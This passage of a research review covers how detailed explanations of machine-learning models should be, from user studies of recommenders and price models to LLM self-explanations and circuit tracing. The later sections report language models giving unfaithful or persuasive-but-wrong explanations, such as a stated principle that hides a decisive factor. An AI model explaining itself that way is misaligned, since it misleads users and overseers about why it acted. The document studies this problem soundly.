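Kulesza and colleagues tested whether a middle level of detail works best. Their song recommender first searched about 200,000 users of the music service Last.fm for the 15 whose taste was closest to the participant's, and picked 20 artists those users played. It then used 100 decision trees to predict which of those artists' songs the participant would like, based on features such as tempo and loudness.

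Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight songs recommended by a program, with an explanation on paper in front of them. After each song, they said why they thought the program had chosen it. Their score was the number of correct things they said about the program minus the number of incorrect ones, scaled to 0 to 10. The researchers varied soundness by changing how they described the decision trees, and completeness by changing how much else they explained.

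| Explanation | People | How it described the trees | What else it included | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | 4 | Four of the real trees | 15 similar listeners, the program's confidence, a flowchart of both stages | Three of the top four scores |
| Medium on both | 5 | One tree that imitated the 100 | 10 similar listeners, the program's confidence | Mostly among the lowest scores |
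| Sound but incomplete | 4 | Four of the real trees | 5 similar listeners | Among the lowest scores |
| Unsound but complete | 4 | A rule about a single feature | 15 similar listeners, the program's confidence, a flowchart of both stages | Second-highest average |

Contrary to what Kulesza and colleagues had expected, the fullest explanation did not overload people and the medium one was not the "sweet spot". People who got complete explanations also found them most worth the effort, even when the explanations were unsound. Anik and Bunt's participants similarly preferred detailed descriptions of training data, although these took more effort to read.

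The sample is far too small to settle the matter. If the explanations had made no difference, one group or another would still take three of the top four places about 12% of the time. The scoring may also favour people who received more information, because they had more to talk about. But the people with complete explanations mentioned more correct features than the others (5.5 per person against 4.3) and fewer incorrect ones (4.6 against 6.3).

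The unsound but complete explanations received the three lowest trust scores in the study. One person complained, "It says loudness again," and couldn't see why the program never used anything else. So the people given these explanations noticed that something was wrong but couldn't tell what. They rated the explanations as incomplete as well as inaccurate, although the explanations covered both stages of the program.

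It is less clear why the sound but incomplete explanations did badly. People who saw the real trees expressed uncertainty about twice as often as the rest, so the trees were probably hard to follow. Kulesza and colleagues also suggest that the trees drew attention away from the flowchart. People with sound explanations looked at the flowchart about half as often as people with unsound ones, but half of the people with sound explanations never received it, which could account for the whole difference.

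In this experiment, more complete explanations mostly covered more of the program, rather than describing the same part in finer units. A less complete explanation was like a lender giving an applicant all eight contributions without mentioning that it adds them up and refuses anyone whose total is below zero. The results are therefore evidence against leaving out a stage of the model, but they provide little evidence about grouping features.

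Even with a full list of the features the program used, every participant assumed at some point that it used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. Adding "among other things" to a short list could therefore lead readers to invent the other things.

### Showing fewer words of a review

In two-stage text classifiers like those Jacovi and Goldberg examined, researchers call the selected words a rationale. They often train the classifier to select as few words as possible because they assume people understand short rationales more easily. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption with 100 film reviews and 110 online workers.

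The workers saw between 10% and 50% of each review, with dots in place of the rest, and guessed whether the full review was positive or negative. For comparison, they also saw randomly chosen words that made up the same share of a review. With 10% of the text, they were right 61% of the time with the rationales and 63% of the time with random words. The table gives their scores on negative reviews. (The score, called F1, combines how many of the negative reviews people identified with how often they were right when they answered "negative".)

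| Share of the review shown | Words the classifier chose | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The shortest rationales were no better than random words, but the data don't show that they were worse. With roughly 600 answers for each length and type of text, a difference of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. The significant difference that Shen and colleagues report is in which answers people gave, not in how often they were right.

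Shen and colleagues suggest that people's accuracy levels off once they see about 40% of a review, whereas most earlier work on these reviews used rationales of 10–30%. The scores for negative reviews fit this levelling off, but for positive reviews the score for rationales was still rising, from 0.81 at 40% to 0.85 at 50%.

A longer rationale also gave people more of the review to judge, so the experiment changed the evidence as well as the explanation. Even random words became more useful when there were more of them. People reading a highlighted review can normally see the rest of the text, so they might need far fewer highlights. The researchers also used only reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly, so anyone who judged a review correctly also predicted the classifier's label. The results therefore show how much of a film review people need to tell whether the critic liked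 the film, not how much explanation they need to understand a classifier.

Shortening an explanation can remove the context that gives a word its meaning. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a short rationale includes "life-affirming" but leaves out the "not" in front of it. The lender's short list has less of this problem, because "late payments −0.20" means the same thing whether or not the other rows are there.

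### Two features or eight

Much larger experiments have tested whether people can predict a model's output better if it uses fewer features. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments on apartment prices, with 3,800 participants in total. The first had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each group. They guessed what price a model would predict for apartments in New York, each described by eight facts such as floor area and distance from the subway.

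One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while the other used all eight facts. Like the lender's model, both versions added up weighted features. Participants saw either the weights or a box without them. The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices closer to the US median. The table shows the average gap between people's guesses and the model's predictions.

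| What people saw | New York prices (average $1.2 million) | US prices (average $120,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, with weights | $132,000 | $12,000 |
| Two features, no weights | $206,000 | $20,000 |
| Eight features, no weights | $239,000 | $22,000 |
| Eight features, with weights | $261,000 | $26,000 |

People predicted the two-feature model's output much better when they could see its weights. This is partly because the weights stayed on the screen and two products are easier to add up than eight.

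The last row is more surprising, because people who saw all eight weights made worse predictions than people who saw none, even though the weights described the model exactly. This is some of the best evidence that extra detail can reduce understanding rather than just being ignored. It isn't conclusive, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed the pattern after the experiments, and their significance test compared this group with the other three combined. But the same order appeared in both experiments. The particular weights may also have confused people. For example, the eight-feature model lowered its price estimate for each additional room because it already counted bedrooms and bathrooms separately.

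The people who did best had a simpler model rather than a shorter explanation of the same model. If a designer showed only two weights from the eight-feature model, people would predict wrongly whenever the other six features mattered. The experiments hardly showed this difference because the researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same price. The results therefore support Rudin's argument for using simple models more than they support trimming the explanations of complicated ones.

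Being better at predicting the model's output didn't help people use it. Participants also estimated each apartment's price after seeing the model's prediction. For ordinary apartments in New York, those who saw the two-feature model with its weights gave estimates that were on average $155,000 away from the model's, compared with $151,000 for those who saw the eight-feature model without weights. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's prediction.

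### Catching large mistakes

The experiments also included apartments on which the model was badly wrong. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see that weight had a good clue that the price was wrong. But in the first two experiments, they corrected the model's price for this apartment less than people who couldn't see any weights.

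Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw the model, which made them look at each apartment first. Seeing the weights then did no detectable harm.

The fourth experiment tested the idea more directly with 800 people and only the two-feature model. Half of them saw a warning when an apartment was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the weights valued the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million on average, compared with $1.32 million for those who didn't see them. With the warning, both groups valued it at $1.27 million.

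The harm therefore depended on whether people noticed the unusual apartment, but "information overload" may not describe the cause well, since just two weights were enough to produce the effect. The weights may also have made the model's price look well justified. Either way, cutting the explanation from eight features to two wouldn't have solved the problem, whereas adding a single sentence did. A shorter explanation can help people predict a model without helping them catch its mistakes.

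Detail may have a similar effect on doctors. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites a study by Bussone and colleagues in which overly detailed explanations from a clinical decision aid increased trust but led to over-reliance. Short explanations, or none, avoided the over-reliance but lowered trust.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

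Lage and colleagues tested what makes an explanation hard to use. They wrote sets of if-then rules about which meals or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. With the rules in view, participants worked out what the system would recommend, checked a recommendation, or decided whether a change to the alien's situation would affect the result.

The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed data from the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take long breaks. They varied the length of the rules, how often the same condition appeared, and how many new concepts the rules contained. A concept is a combination of conditions that several rules use. In the lender's case, one line might define "risky borrower" as someone with high debt or late payments, and later lines could use that term. The table shows how each change affected the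 time people took to reach a correct answer.

| Change to the explanation | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more concept | +5.9 seconds | +6.0 seconds |
| One more line | +1.0 seconds | +1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each rule's outcome | +1.6 seconds | +2.4 seconds |
| One more repetition of a condition | +0.9 seconds | +1.9 seconds |
| Concepts written out in full instead of named | −7.9 seconds | −13.0 seconds |

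New concepts had a significant effect for both meals and medicines, length had one for only one of the two, and repetition had no significant effect for either. Designers who want to save readers time should therefore focus more on limiting new concepts than on cutting a few lines.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues told people to put accuracy before speed, and people could reread the rules as often as they liked, so harder explanations mostly slowed them down. With a time limit, or without the rules in view, the same difficulties might have caused mistakes. The researchers also excluded more than half of the people they recruited, including those who couldn't answer the practice questions, and those people may need simpler explanations the most.

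The last row of the table suggests a risk in grouping features. Naming a combination of conditions makes each rule shorter, but it slowed people down. Lage and colleagues hadn't expected this and didn't test the cause. The named concepts may have made the rules harder to scan, or people may have needed more time to read two lines instead of one. However, every question in the study required people to use every concept. An applicant who only wants to know which group hurt most can read "credit record −0.50" without working out what is in it, and may lose time only when asking about something inside the group, such as debt.

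A familiar name may also take less effort to understand than an unfamiliar one. Lage and colleagues cite work by Schmid and colleagues in which recognisable concepts sometimes helped people follow a program faster. Most applicants know roughly what a credit record contains, but few would guess that "Stability" combines job tenure and postcode.

### What a group blurs

How much readers lose from grouping should depend on whether the things in a group have similar effects. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, use this idea to create groups automatically. They explain reward functions, which are the rules that score how well an AI agent is doing. Their method chooses groups that maximise

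I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z)

Here X is the detailed set of features, Z is the grouped version and Y is the reward. I(Y; Z) is how much information the groups give about the reward, and I(X; Z) is how much detail about the features they keep. The setting β controls how heavily the method penalizes detail. Raising it makes the method merge features with similar rewards into fewer, broader groups.

In experiments with two tasks, moving across a grid and collecting coloured samples, people reported more mental effort when the explanations kept more detail. When grouping distorted the reward more, people had a poorer understanding of which features the agent was rewarded for. A second measure of understanding, based on the agent's behaviour, was related to distortion only in the grid task. Sanneman and colleagues point out that the sample-collection task had more complicated pictures, so the way a grouped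 explanation looks may also matter.

These correlations fit a trade-off, but they don't show that coarser explanations teach people more. Broader groups saved effort but reduced understanding to the extent that they hid real differences. By this logic, the lender could merge debt and late payments with little loss of understanding, because their contributions are similar (−0.25 and −0.20). Merging job tenure with postcode, as the "Stability" group did, reduces understanding more because their contributions have opposite signs.

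The best features to remove are those that have no effect. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 25-participant study in which Bansal and colleagues identified removing irrelevant features as one way to improve people's mental models of an AI. The survey also notes that user studies of explanations often give inconsistent results.

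Studies that measure detail by counting what an explanation contains are harder to interpret. According to *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), participants in an earlier study were most accurate with explanations of at most eight concepts. But the number of features made no detectable difference in Dinu and colleagues' experiment, and simpler heatmaps clearly helped in only one of Colin and colleagues' tasks.

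### Removing the direction of an effect

A designer can also simplify a feature attribution by leaving out which answer each feature favoured. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared two sets of bars. The first showed which of two answers each feature pushed the AI towards, and how strongly. The simpler set showed how much each feature supported the AI's answer, but left out what that answer was and any influence against it.

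In the main experiment, 335 people predicted an AI's output from five features of a person, a forest or a wine. They practised on ten cases with feedback, then made test predictions both with and without explanations. They did all of this twice. The table shows how often their test predictions were right.

| Bars in practice | Bars in the test | Income | Forest type | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
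| With direction | Yes | 86% | 95% | 84% |
| Without direction | Yes | 80% | 62% | 65% |
| With direction | No | 80% | 57% | 67% |
| Without direction | No | 74% | 59% | 69% |
| None | No | 68% | 58% | 61% |

With the explanation on the screen, showing direction helped people a great deal on the forest and wine tasks. But they could get the answer by checking which colour of bar was longer in total, without understanding why the AI treats certain wines as good. When the bars were removed, people who had practised with directions did not do significantly better than those who had practised without them. Only one of the six groups who had practised with bars then did significantly better than people who had never seen an explanation.

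Removing the directions still changed how people read the bars, and it left them with more to work out. Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 20 students to think aloud during a similar task. With directions, everyone who used the bars added up the influences for each answer, focusing mostly on the largest. Without directions, students used several strategies. Some looked for patterns in the lengths of the bars and ignored the features' values, which is a mistake because a feature's importance depends on its value. Some got confused and stopped using the explanation.

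Some students who saw no explanation concentrated on only a few of the five features. People therefore choose what to focus on even when there is little to read. A designer can save them that effort by choosing for them, but only if the designer keeps the features they need.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues varied the number of features only with simulated users, who saw between one and nine. As the number rose, simulated users without an explanation became less accurate, while those who saw bars with directions became more accurate. This suggests that extra features do no harm if their directions are clear. But the researchers built the simulation from the behaviour of people who had only seen five features, so it can't show whether nine bars would overwhelm a person. They describe these results as hypotheses for later experiments.

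### What experts do with more detail

Most of these experiments used members of the public or students as participants. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed seven machine learning developers who already used explanation tools, to find out what happens when developers see several summaries of a model instead of one.

The usual SHAP summary ranks features by the average size of their attributions across all the training examples, which can hide how much a feature's importance varies between examples. In a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000, capital gains ranked third by average size because they had an enormous effect on the predictions for a few people, though they had hardly any effect for most. They were among the three most important features for only 20% of people. Hours worked had a much lower average but were in the top three for 34%.

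The developers first saw the usual ranking alone, then alongside three others, which ranked features by the full range of their attributions, by the range without the extremes, and by how often each feature was in the top three. Five of the seven developers used differences between the rankings to look for interesting behaviour or errors. One developer, examining a model of the risk of death, investigated a feature from the top-three ranking and found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, an implausible value that suggested a fault in the data.

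The extra rankings also made the developers less sure that they understood the model. Okeson and colleagues count this as a benefit, since experienced users often trust such charts too much. It probably is, but the study didn't measure whether the developers' conclusions became more accurate. The developers also all saw the single ranking first, so some of the doubt could have come from taking a second look.

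The first set of charts already included detailed plots of every feature's attributions, from which the developers could have worked out much of what the new rankings showed. Most of them still based their first answers on the few features at the top of the usual ranking. More detail, in a form they could compare quickly, changed their minds. For these readers, it was useful to add three short summaries while keeping the long plots, which were not enough on their own.

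Four rankings may not help a loan applicant. The developers knew to look at the data when two rankings differed, but an applicant can't do that. One developer still felt "a little confused" and didn't know which ranking to trust. Several worried about how long it would take to compare them all, and one said that people in industry often don't have time to look beyond the first chart.

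## Do the findings hold for large language models?

Most of the models in these experiments took a fixed set of inputs and produced a single label or price, whereas a large language model reads text of almost any length and writes text in reply. Suppose the lender gives a language model the applicant's whole file, including a year of bank statements and letters. The file may run to tens of thousands of words, so a score for every word would be as hard to read as a score for every pixel. The model can also write the applicant a letter explaining its reasons. The letter will be short and easy to follow, but the reasons it gives may have little to do with what caused the refusal. Researchers who can inspect the model's internals can trace the refusal through thousands of components, in far finer detail than any heatmap.

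Faithfulness is also harder to measure. The opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that deletion tests are unreliable for language models. A model may still predict a text's sentiment after every word that expresses it is deleted, because it can rely on what it learned in training. Removing a comma or rerunning the same prompt can also change the answer. So the output may change after the deletion of words that mattered little, or stay the same after the deletion of words that did matter.

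### Attributions put into words

People who ask a chatbot about a document probably expect an explanation in words. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared attributions turned into sentences with the reasons that models write themselves. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Hong and Roth used MExGen, an automatic grouping method, to find the parts of the passage that mattered most. They then put the result into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the quoted text.

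A predictor then saw a question and the model's answer, and had to predict the same model's answer to another question about the same passage. It made these predictions with and without the explanation, for 1,204 pairs of questions per model. The predictor was another language model, GPT-5 mini, and no people took part. The table shows averages for the three models.

| Explanation of the first answer | Average length (words) | Gain in exactly right predictions (points) |
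|---|---|---|
| Most important word | 10 | −0.3 |
| Most important sentence | 37 | +13.8 |
| That sentence and its most important word | 46 | +8.6 |
| The same evidence, rewritten by a language model | 31 | +2.1 |
| The model's reasons, written after its answer | 23 | +3.5 |
| The model's reasoning, written before its answer | 33 | +21.5 |

Quoting three sentences instead of one raised the gain to 16.9 points. With one or two words the gain was close to zero, and with three words it was still small.

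These results seem to favour coarser units. They even suggest that extra detail can make an explanation less useful, since adding the most important word to the sentence lowered the gain from 13.8 to 8.6 points. But the results depend on the predictor. Hong and Roth repeated the test on one of the three models, Llama-3, with DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor. The gain from a sentence was then 3.9 points instead of 16.9, and adding the word made no difference. Given the same sentence, the two predictors made the same prediction only 29% of the time. If two language models make such different predictions from the same explanation, neither is a safe guide to how a person would understand it.

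It is also unclear whether the quoted sentences helped the predictor by giving it information about the model or by giving it part of the passage. The prompts in the paper's appendix contain the questions and the answer but not the passage. One quoted sentence describes a method that the engineer Arthur Woolf invented in 1804 and the engine he patented in 1805. The rewritten version keeps only the patent, so it couldn't help with a question about the invention. Losing such details may be why rewriting removed most of the gain.

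Random sentences raised Llama-3's accuracy by only 4.5 points, so the attribution method's choice of sentence mattered. But if questions about a passage tend to cluster around the same few sentences, the chosen sentence may simply be more likely to contain the next answer. A person who can see the passage would already have that information and might gain much less.

The models' own reasoning raises a similar problem. Llama-3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from information about the passage rather than about Llama-3 in particular.

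### Do a model's own reasons help predict it?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that avoids the missing-passage problem. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered yes-or-no questions and explained their answers. In one task, the model read a short description of a patient and judged whether the patient had heart disease. A predictor then saw a second real patient who differed from the first in at most two features, and predicted the model's answer for that patient with and without the model's explanation of its first answer. The predictor had the full description of both patients, so the explanation couldn't help by supplying missing facts about them.

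Mayne and colleagues measured the benefit as

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it. NSG, or normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, NSG is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%.

Over 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations helped. NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, and plain accuracy rose by about 4 to 11 points. The benefit also depended heavily on the subject, with NSG averaging 43% across the models for diabetes cases but only 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. The predictors were again language models, this time five of them.

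Some of the benefit may come from reading any sensible explanation. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. NSG was then 28–33%, compared with 30–36% for the models' own explanations, so the substitutes delivered roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. They attribute the rest to a model's knowledge of itself, which an outsider lacks. The difference was small but consistent across all five families. Most of the benefit seems to come from reasons that any capable model would give for the same answer. Such reasons are useful as long as the model decides in the usual way, but they would not help an applicant find out that a lender's model is unusually biased against certain postcodes.

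Mayne and colleagues also counted explanations that left all five predictors wrong. The rate was about 6–9% for the larger commercial models and up to 15% for the smallest open one. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on into four men and swerving into four women. It drove straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. The stated principle is easy to apply but gives the wrong prediction because it omits the pedestrians' sex, which made the difference, just as the lender's short list omits the postcode. In the other tasks, however, misleading explanations mostly involved ordinary factors such as education rather than race or sex. Mayne and colleagues think the models were usually struggling to put their reasons into words, not hiding a bias.

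A developer may be able to train a model to disclose more of what influences its answers. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether the answer changed. Suppose a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If adding "secretly" changes its answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention that word. Cheah and colleagues rewarded two models for mentioning the insertion when it changed the answer and leaving it out when it didn't. The correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66.

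Cheah and colleagues also trained models only to predict whether an insertion would change their answers. The models learned to do this, but still rarely mentioned the insertion when they explained their answers. So a missing reason doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. This is encouraging for designers who want faithful, readable explanations, because naming the right word needn't make an explanation longer. But skills learned on one kind of insertion carried over weakly, if at all, to another, and the experiments didn't test the explanations on human readers.

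### People reading a model's reasoning

Some models write a long reasoning text before they answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in such a text influenced later ones. The study used texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 school maths problems. To find the real influences, the researchers removed one sentence and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the removed sentence as a cause.

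Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. For each question, they had to choose which one of four marked sentences was a cause of a later marked sentence. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. A scientific background didn't help, and neither did spending longer on a question. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time.

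Accuracy was 38% on DeepSeek-R1's texts but 21% on Qwen3-32B's, which is worse than guessing. People seem to have drawn consistent but wrong conclusions from Qwen's texts. Similarly, Xuan and colleagues' participants did worse than chance on what an explanation left open. But there were only about 25 questions per model, so the choice of questions could explain some of the difference.

The readers' mistake is narrower than it may sound. They may have been looking for where a sentence's content came from, while the test measured which earlier sentence would change it if removed. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that sentence the model began the next step differently. An earlier sentence that restates the problem, including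 the 60 metres, looks like a more natural source, but removing it had no such effect, probably because the number also appears in the problem itself. When the same information appears twice, removing either copy may change nothing, even if the model used both.

The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people can't trace influence through such a text by reading it, but weaker evidence that they learn nothing useful from it. Many of the people who predicted best in Baer and colleagues' study couldn't state the rule they were using, and someone might also predict a language model well without knowing which sentence mattered. So these results don't contradict the gains that Mayne and colleagues found, which came from different readers, mostly shorter explanations and a different task. The most direct way to find out whether people learn something useful would be to give them Mayne and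 colleagues' prediction test.

### Good arguments for wrong answers

A fluent explanation can also persuade people that a wrong answer is right. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite recent studies by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, in which people often found a language model's explanation persuasive even when its answer was wrong. Ajwani and colleagues call this "adversarial helpfulness". Kim and colleagues found much the same with pictures. But prose may be more dangerous than a heatmap, because a bad argument can be as well written as a good one, while a speckled heatmap looks unreliable.

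A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer can still be faithful, because the model may have made its mistake for exactly the reasons it gives. A reader who accepts the explanation would then believe a wrong answer while correctly understanding why the model gave it. Measuring only whether people accept the answer therefore doesn't show whether the explanation misled them about the model.

In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) show that a reasoning text can strongly steer its reader, at least when the reader is a language model. They took the reasoning one model had written about a clinical calculation, removed any statement of the answer, and gave it to other models in place of their own reasoning. Agreement between models rose from 25% to as much as 66%, and some of the shared answers were wrong. Reasoning that leads a reader to the first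 model's mistake helps that reader predict the model, but it would mislead a doctor who wants the right figure.

Pal and colleagues also asked 15 computing and healthcare researchers to rate four kinds of reasoning text. The kinds that produced more agreement between models tended to be rated clearer. But the researchers didn't use the texts for anything, partly because many of them lacked the medical knowledge for the calculations, so their ratings are evidence about plausibility rather than understanding.

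### Attribution graphs

The most detailed explanations of language models come from circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Unlike a feature attribution, it also covers the steps between input and output.

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a substitute for part of the network. The substitute consists of millions of "features", here meaning internal components and not parts of the input. Only a few are active at a time, and many match an idea that people can name. For a particular prompt, the researchers calculate the direct effect of each active feature on each later one:

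A = a × w

Here *a* is how active the earlier feature is, and *w* is the strength of its connection to the later one. A diagram of these effects, called an attribution graph, runs from the words of the prompt through the features to the next word.

About a hundred features are active for each word or piece of a word, so even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Researchers make the graph readable in stages, and each stage can make it less faithful to the model.

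The substitute only approximates the original model. For a small test model, the largest substitute chose the same next word as the original on about half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, the researchers add corrections that make the outputs match exactly. The substitute might still reach the same output in a different way, so they also change some features and check whether the original model responds as the graph predicts. It mostly does, with some deviations.

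Next, they prune the graph by keeping only the features and connections that most affect the output. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the features but reduces the share of the model's behaviour that the graph explains by only 20%. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections.

Finally, a researcher groups similar features into "supernodes" and names each one. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The simplified graph is easy to follow. Its three main paths lead from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to a supernode called "say DAG".

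But "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words the model draws on. Circuit tracing doesn't explain attention. A reader who took the graph to be complete would wrongly conclude that "National" hardly mattered. So even a very detailed explanation can have an important gap, and simplifying the explanation makes the gap harder to notice.

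### Automatic grouping

Anthropic released its tools in May 2025 and noted in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. Researchers at several other organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since helped replicate and extend the work, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs. Later research has concentrated on grouping features, because doing this by hand can take one to two hours per graph. For example, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes fixed rules that group features by how they respond to a set of related prompts.

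Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, instead had a language model describe each feature and group the descriptions, for about five to sixty cents per graph. They told it to make the groups broader or narrower depending on the prompt. For example, when the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for neighbouring states can share a group, but Texas should have its own. On 100 questions of this kind, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country 97 times. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the way the model was already known to calculate.

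Patel and colleagues then compared the automatic groups with groups made by people on 15 graphs. A language model read a description of a group and tried to pick which one of ten features belonged to it. It was right 67% of the time with the human-made groups and 81% with automatic groups of similar size. When the automatic method sorted every feature in the graph, its groups were more than six times as large and the model was right 93% of the time.

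This doesn't mean that coarser groups are better, because the test never required telling one group from another. The nine wrong options were always features that the method had left out of every group, so a method that merged two quite different groups might score almost as well on it.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) check whether opposite effects cancel out within a group, as they did in the lender's "Stability" group. Their method groups features that respond to the same words and push the output in the same direction. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of feature pairs within a group had opposite effects on every output the researchers tracked, compared with 14–20% for three standard grouping methods. An automatic method that ignores direction can therefore easily group opposite effects together, so that one hides the other.

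Language models also wrote labels for the groups, and other language models then tried to predict each group's behaviour from its label. The automatic labels were about as good as human ones for predicting which words activate a group (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78) and better for predicting the group's effect on the output (0.81 against 0.65).

The 20% loss that Ameisen and colleagues report comes from pruning alone, and how much grouping adds to it is less clear. Patel and colleagues found that switching off the group for the state made the right capital less likely, and doubling the group's strength made it more likely. This shows that their groups affect the model's answers, but it doesn't measure how much of the behaviour a reader could still work out from the grouped graph. The readers in both sets of tests were language models, and there seems to be no published experiment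 on whether people understand a model better from a grouped graph than from a fuller one. One would be fairly easy to design. People could study one version of the graph and then predict how the answer changes when someone switches off a group or a single feature.

### Which findings carry over

Some of the earlier conclusions don't depend on the type of model. A true statement can mislead by omission, and a group total can hide effects with opposite signs, whether the explanation covers eight contributions or a thousand internal features.

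Findings about readers probably apply to large language models too, because the readers are still people with limited memory who fill gaps with their own assumptions and find some wrong answers convincing. The studies that Herrewijnen and colleagues cite support the last point directly for language models. Levy and colleagues' results are consistent with readers filling gaps, but they cover only two open models and easy maths problems.

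Findings about the best size for an explanation's units are much less secure. Colin and colleagues' results suggested that the units should match the size of what the model relies on. Hong and Roth's finding that sentences work better than words fits this, and so does the failure of coarse labels on arithmetic. But neither result involved human readers. A sentence that helps GPT-5 mini predict an answer may help a person more, because people tire of long lists, or less, because they have already read the passage.

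The clearest gap in the research on current language models is an experiment with people that varies the detail and the faithfulness of explanations separately. Researchers could run one with Cheah and colleagues' insertions, where they know whether an inserted word changed the model's answer. Some people could read an explanation that names the word, some a vaguer one that mentions only "the way the question was phrased", and some a specific or vague explanation that attributes the answer to something else. All of them would then predict the model's answers to new questions, with and without similar insertions. If people predicted as well from the vague explanation as from the one that names the word, that would be much better evidence for less detailed explanations than high ratings for clarity.
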